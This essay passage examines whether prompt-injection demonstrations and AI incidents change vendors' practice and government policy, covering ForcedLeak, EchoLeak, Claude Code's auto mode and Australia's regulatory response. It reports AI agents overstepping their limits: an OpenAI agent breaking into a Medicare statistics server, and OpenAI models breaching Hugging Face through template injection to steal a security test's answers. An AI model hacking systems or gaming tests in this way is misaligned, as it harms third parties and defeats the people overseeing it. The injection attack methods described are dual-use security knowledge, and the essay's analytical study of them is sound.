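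It is harder to tell what prompted Salesforce's changes. On 28 July 2025 the company received a report of ForcedLeak, an injection that could extract customer data from its Agentforce product. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* explains that the data could escape because Salesforce's list of approved web addresses included expired domains. Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September.

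Salesforce made Agentforce ask for human confirmation more often. Its public log, *Security Advisories*, records the change for two actions on 14 August and eight more on 25 August, including password resets and cancelled orders. Salesforce cited the risk of prompt injection both times, but it described the steps as "proactive" and named no specific case.

The September change closed the route that ForcedLeak used, so the report is the best explanation for it. The report explains the August changes less well, because asking before cancelling an order would not have stopped data from leaving in a web address. Salesforce may also have planned those changes before it received the report.

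Demonstrations also seem to have less effect on other vendors' products. EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft's Copilot, became public in June 2025, yet Salesforce still had a similar weakness, ForcedLeak, in late July. Itay Ravia, head of Aim Labs, which disclosed EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of that attack, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce patches critical ForcedLeak* (2025). Another flaw, PipeLeak, followed in Salesforce's Agentforce in April 2026.

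According to the same log, Salesforce disconnected Drift, an app made by Salesloft, on 27 August 2025 after identifying a security incident. The next day it disabled all of Salesloft's other integrations as a precaution. This was a much stronger response than adding confirmation requests, although Salesforce also had more to contain. Even without a real incident, a demonstration can prompt a strong response. Superhuman switched off its vulnerable features within three days of a report.

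A vendor's own testing can also explain a change. Anthropic stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages after Ayush Paul's attack, but says its staff had already found the flaw. OpenAI first mentioned Lockdown Mode in February 2026 and released it in June. Willison does not attribute it to an incident.

### Official advice without victims

Governments issued advice on prompt injection without waiting for victims. David C illustrated his warning with an invented job applicant, and the six security agencies that published guidance in May 2026 used hypothetical companies. NIST named indirect injection as an example of a risk when it announced its consultation on agents.

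Some official and professional guidance cites specific demonstrations. OWASP's incident response guide uses EchoLeak as an example. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, issued a notice solely about ForcedLeak and called the flaw an "incident", although it named no victim.

Demonstrations have therefore been enough to produce warnings, though a particular piece of advice can rarely be traced to one demonstration. No government appears to have cited a specific injection case to justify a binding rule. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in 2026, but over a different kind of event.

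### The breach of a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

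OpenAI told the government that its model had made the server run commands submitted through the website's public reporting tool, without logging in. The AI was the attacker, and it exploited a flaw in an ordinary web server. On the published account, nobody planted text for the agent to read, so prompt injection played no part.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information. The company had recorded the episode internally by 12 August but did not contact Services Australia, which runs the website, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days.

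The political response was much faster. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

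This case easily meets the first two conditions. Albanese said the breach "can't be allowed to happen again", and the breach was the only reason for the review.

The third condition is harder, because the government was already worried about AI and hacking. By late May, an advisory under its Protective Security Policy Framework had warned departments of a "vulnerability storm", and in June the security agencies of Australia and its allies published advice on AI-driven threats, which Cyber Daily summarised. Information Age writes that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for legislation, which suggests the government already had some interest in a new law.

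But in April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still described established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The new proposals also match the details of the breach. One recommends considering mandatory, time-bound reporting, which addresses OpenAI's delay. The breach is therefore a convincing explanation for the proposed reporting duty and the timing of the announcement, but a weaker one for the decision to legislate at all.

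These proposals could still affect prompt injection. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". An agent that leaked data on a stranger's instruction would plausibly count as an agentic cyber incident. Another recommendation is to explore ways to encourage reports of near misses, such as protecting companies that disclose them. That could produce evidence about failed injections, which few companies have to report anywhere.

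A third recommendation is to consider making it an offence for a company to develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. It is unclear whether the offence would apply when an outsider's payload caused the conduct. If it did, developers would have a legal reason to test for injection.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026 to steal the answers to a security test. One of the flaws they used was a "template injection", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A template is text with gaps that software fills in. The models put code in the settings of a dataset, and Hugging Face's software ran it while processing the template. Like SQL injection, this attack exploits ordinary software and doesn't require a language model to follow malicious instructions.

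The closest thing to prompt injection was a message board that the agents improvised inside a software storage tool at OpenAI, where they read text left by other agents. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the board as a way to move through the network, and nothing in its account suggests that a message diverted an agent from its task. OpenAI says the models acted as they did because they were trying to complete the test.

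The break-in changed practice at both companies. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened its controls on what could run on them. The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, so the company also changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had missed several warnings, including an alert on 27 June after which its staff decided to let the test continue. It later paused some model work and delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI says it plans to tighten network access, confine agents more strictly, and improve monitoring. Similar measures would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but OpenAI's plans mainly cover its own research systems and would not protect a customer's mail assistant.

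The legal response was modest for an intrusion by an OpenAI agent that reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the government was not prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law. He compared the episode to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

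The break-in may also have drawn attention away from injection. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* treats the incident as evidence that AI security now has to cover more than injection and leaked data. Security teams that contain their agents will be safer from both rogue agents and injection, but buying tools to catch rogue agents may do little about malicious instructions in the text their own assistants read.

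### Attackers with AI agents of their own

On 24 November 2026 the UK's NCSC reported a marked increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not a new type of attack.

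Injection played no visible part in this rise, because the attackers were using their own AI against other people's systems. The NCSC thinks good security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks, which gives organisations a reason to spend on updates and access controls before dealing with injection. Some of that spending would also help against injection, since an assistant with narrower access can leak less.

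Flaws found with AI can also prompt quick action without an attack. In October, Australian officials took several government websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in PHP, a popular programming language, Information Age reports. Those officials could install a fix, but customers can do much less after a demonstration of prompt injection, because no update can remove a language model's general tendency to follow planted instructions.

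### Whether change requires a costly breach

Willison worries that nobody will care about prompt injection unless a case of real harm makes headlines. xAI and Atlassian responded slowly to researchers' reports, which gives his worry some support. So does Australia's shift within seven months from relying on existing law to planning a new regulator.

However, Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor and said there was no sign that anyone's personal details had leaked. But the victim was a public institution, and the well-known company at fault took a long time to admit what had happened. An injection that exposed a few harmless files at a government department might therefore change policy more than one that stole $1 million from a company that kept quiet. Even this is uncertain, because the Hugging Face intrusion was much deeper and equally public, yet it had led to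 little new law in the United States by late August.

The alternative view, that gradual hardening is already under way, has better evidence in products than in legislation. Google, for example, routinely retrains its defences on variants of disclosed attacks. Gavish writes that a faster process has increased the company's output of simulated attack data by 75%. This work needs a steady supply of demonstrated attacks, but it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. The weakness of gradual hardening is that each vendor chooses its own pace, and customers can't easily tell a hardened product from a neglected one.

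Products can also become more dangerous even as their protections improve. In May 2026 Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that connects to Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other services. Spark runs each task in a fresh, isolated environment and never handles the user's passwords directly. These precautions are much stronger than those of most early agents. But because so many people would connect sensitive data to Spark, Willison still called it a possible "top candidate" for the disaster he had forecast.

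### Auto mode as evidence for both sides

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as an option on 24 March 2026 and made it the default on most plans in August. Anthropic justified the new default with experiments and usage data, so no incident meets the test for having caused the change.

Supporters of the gradual-hardening view can point out that auto mode added a check for the many users who had already turned off permission requests entirely, with a setting whose name begins "dangerously-skip". Its original rules blocked an agent from downloading and running outside code or deleting large amounts of cloud storage, among other things.

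People who think practice is loosening see the same change as removing routine human approval from a tool that runs commands on people's computers. In July, Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. That could reflect confidence in a product they know well, or the normalization of deviance that Johann Rehberger describes on his blog, Embrace The Red.

The original rules also allowed an agent to install any software package already on a project's list, because developers do this constantly. Willison pointed out that this would not protect against a tampered version of a listed package, such as the compromised LiteLLM release that had become known that morning.

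Which side is right depends partly on how people use the time they save by not approving commands themselves. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. If that ratio held in ordinary use, auto mode would reduce harmful actions unless agents attempted at least eight times or so as many dangerous commands as before. Auto mode probably makes a developer who runs one agent safer, but it may not do so for a developer who leaves ten agents working overnight, each reading web pages and bug reports written by strangers.
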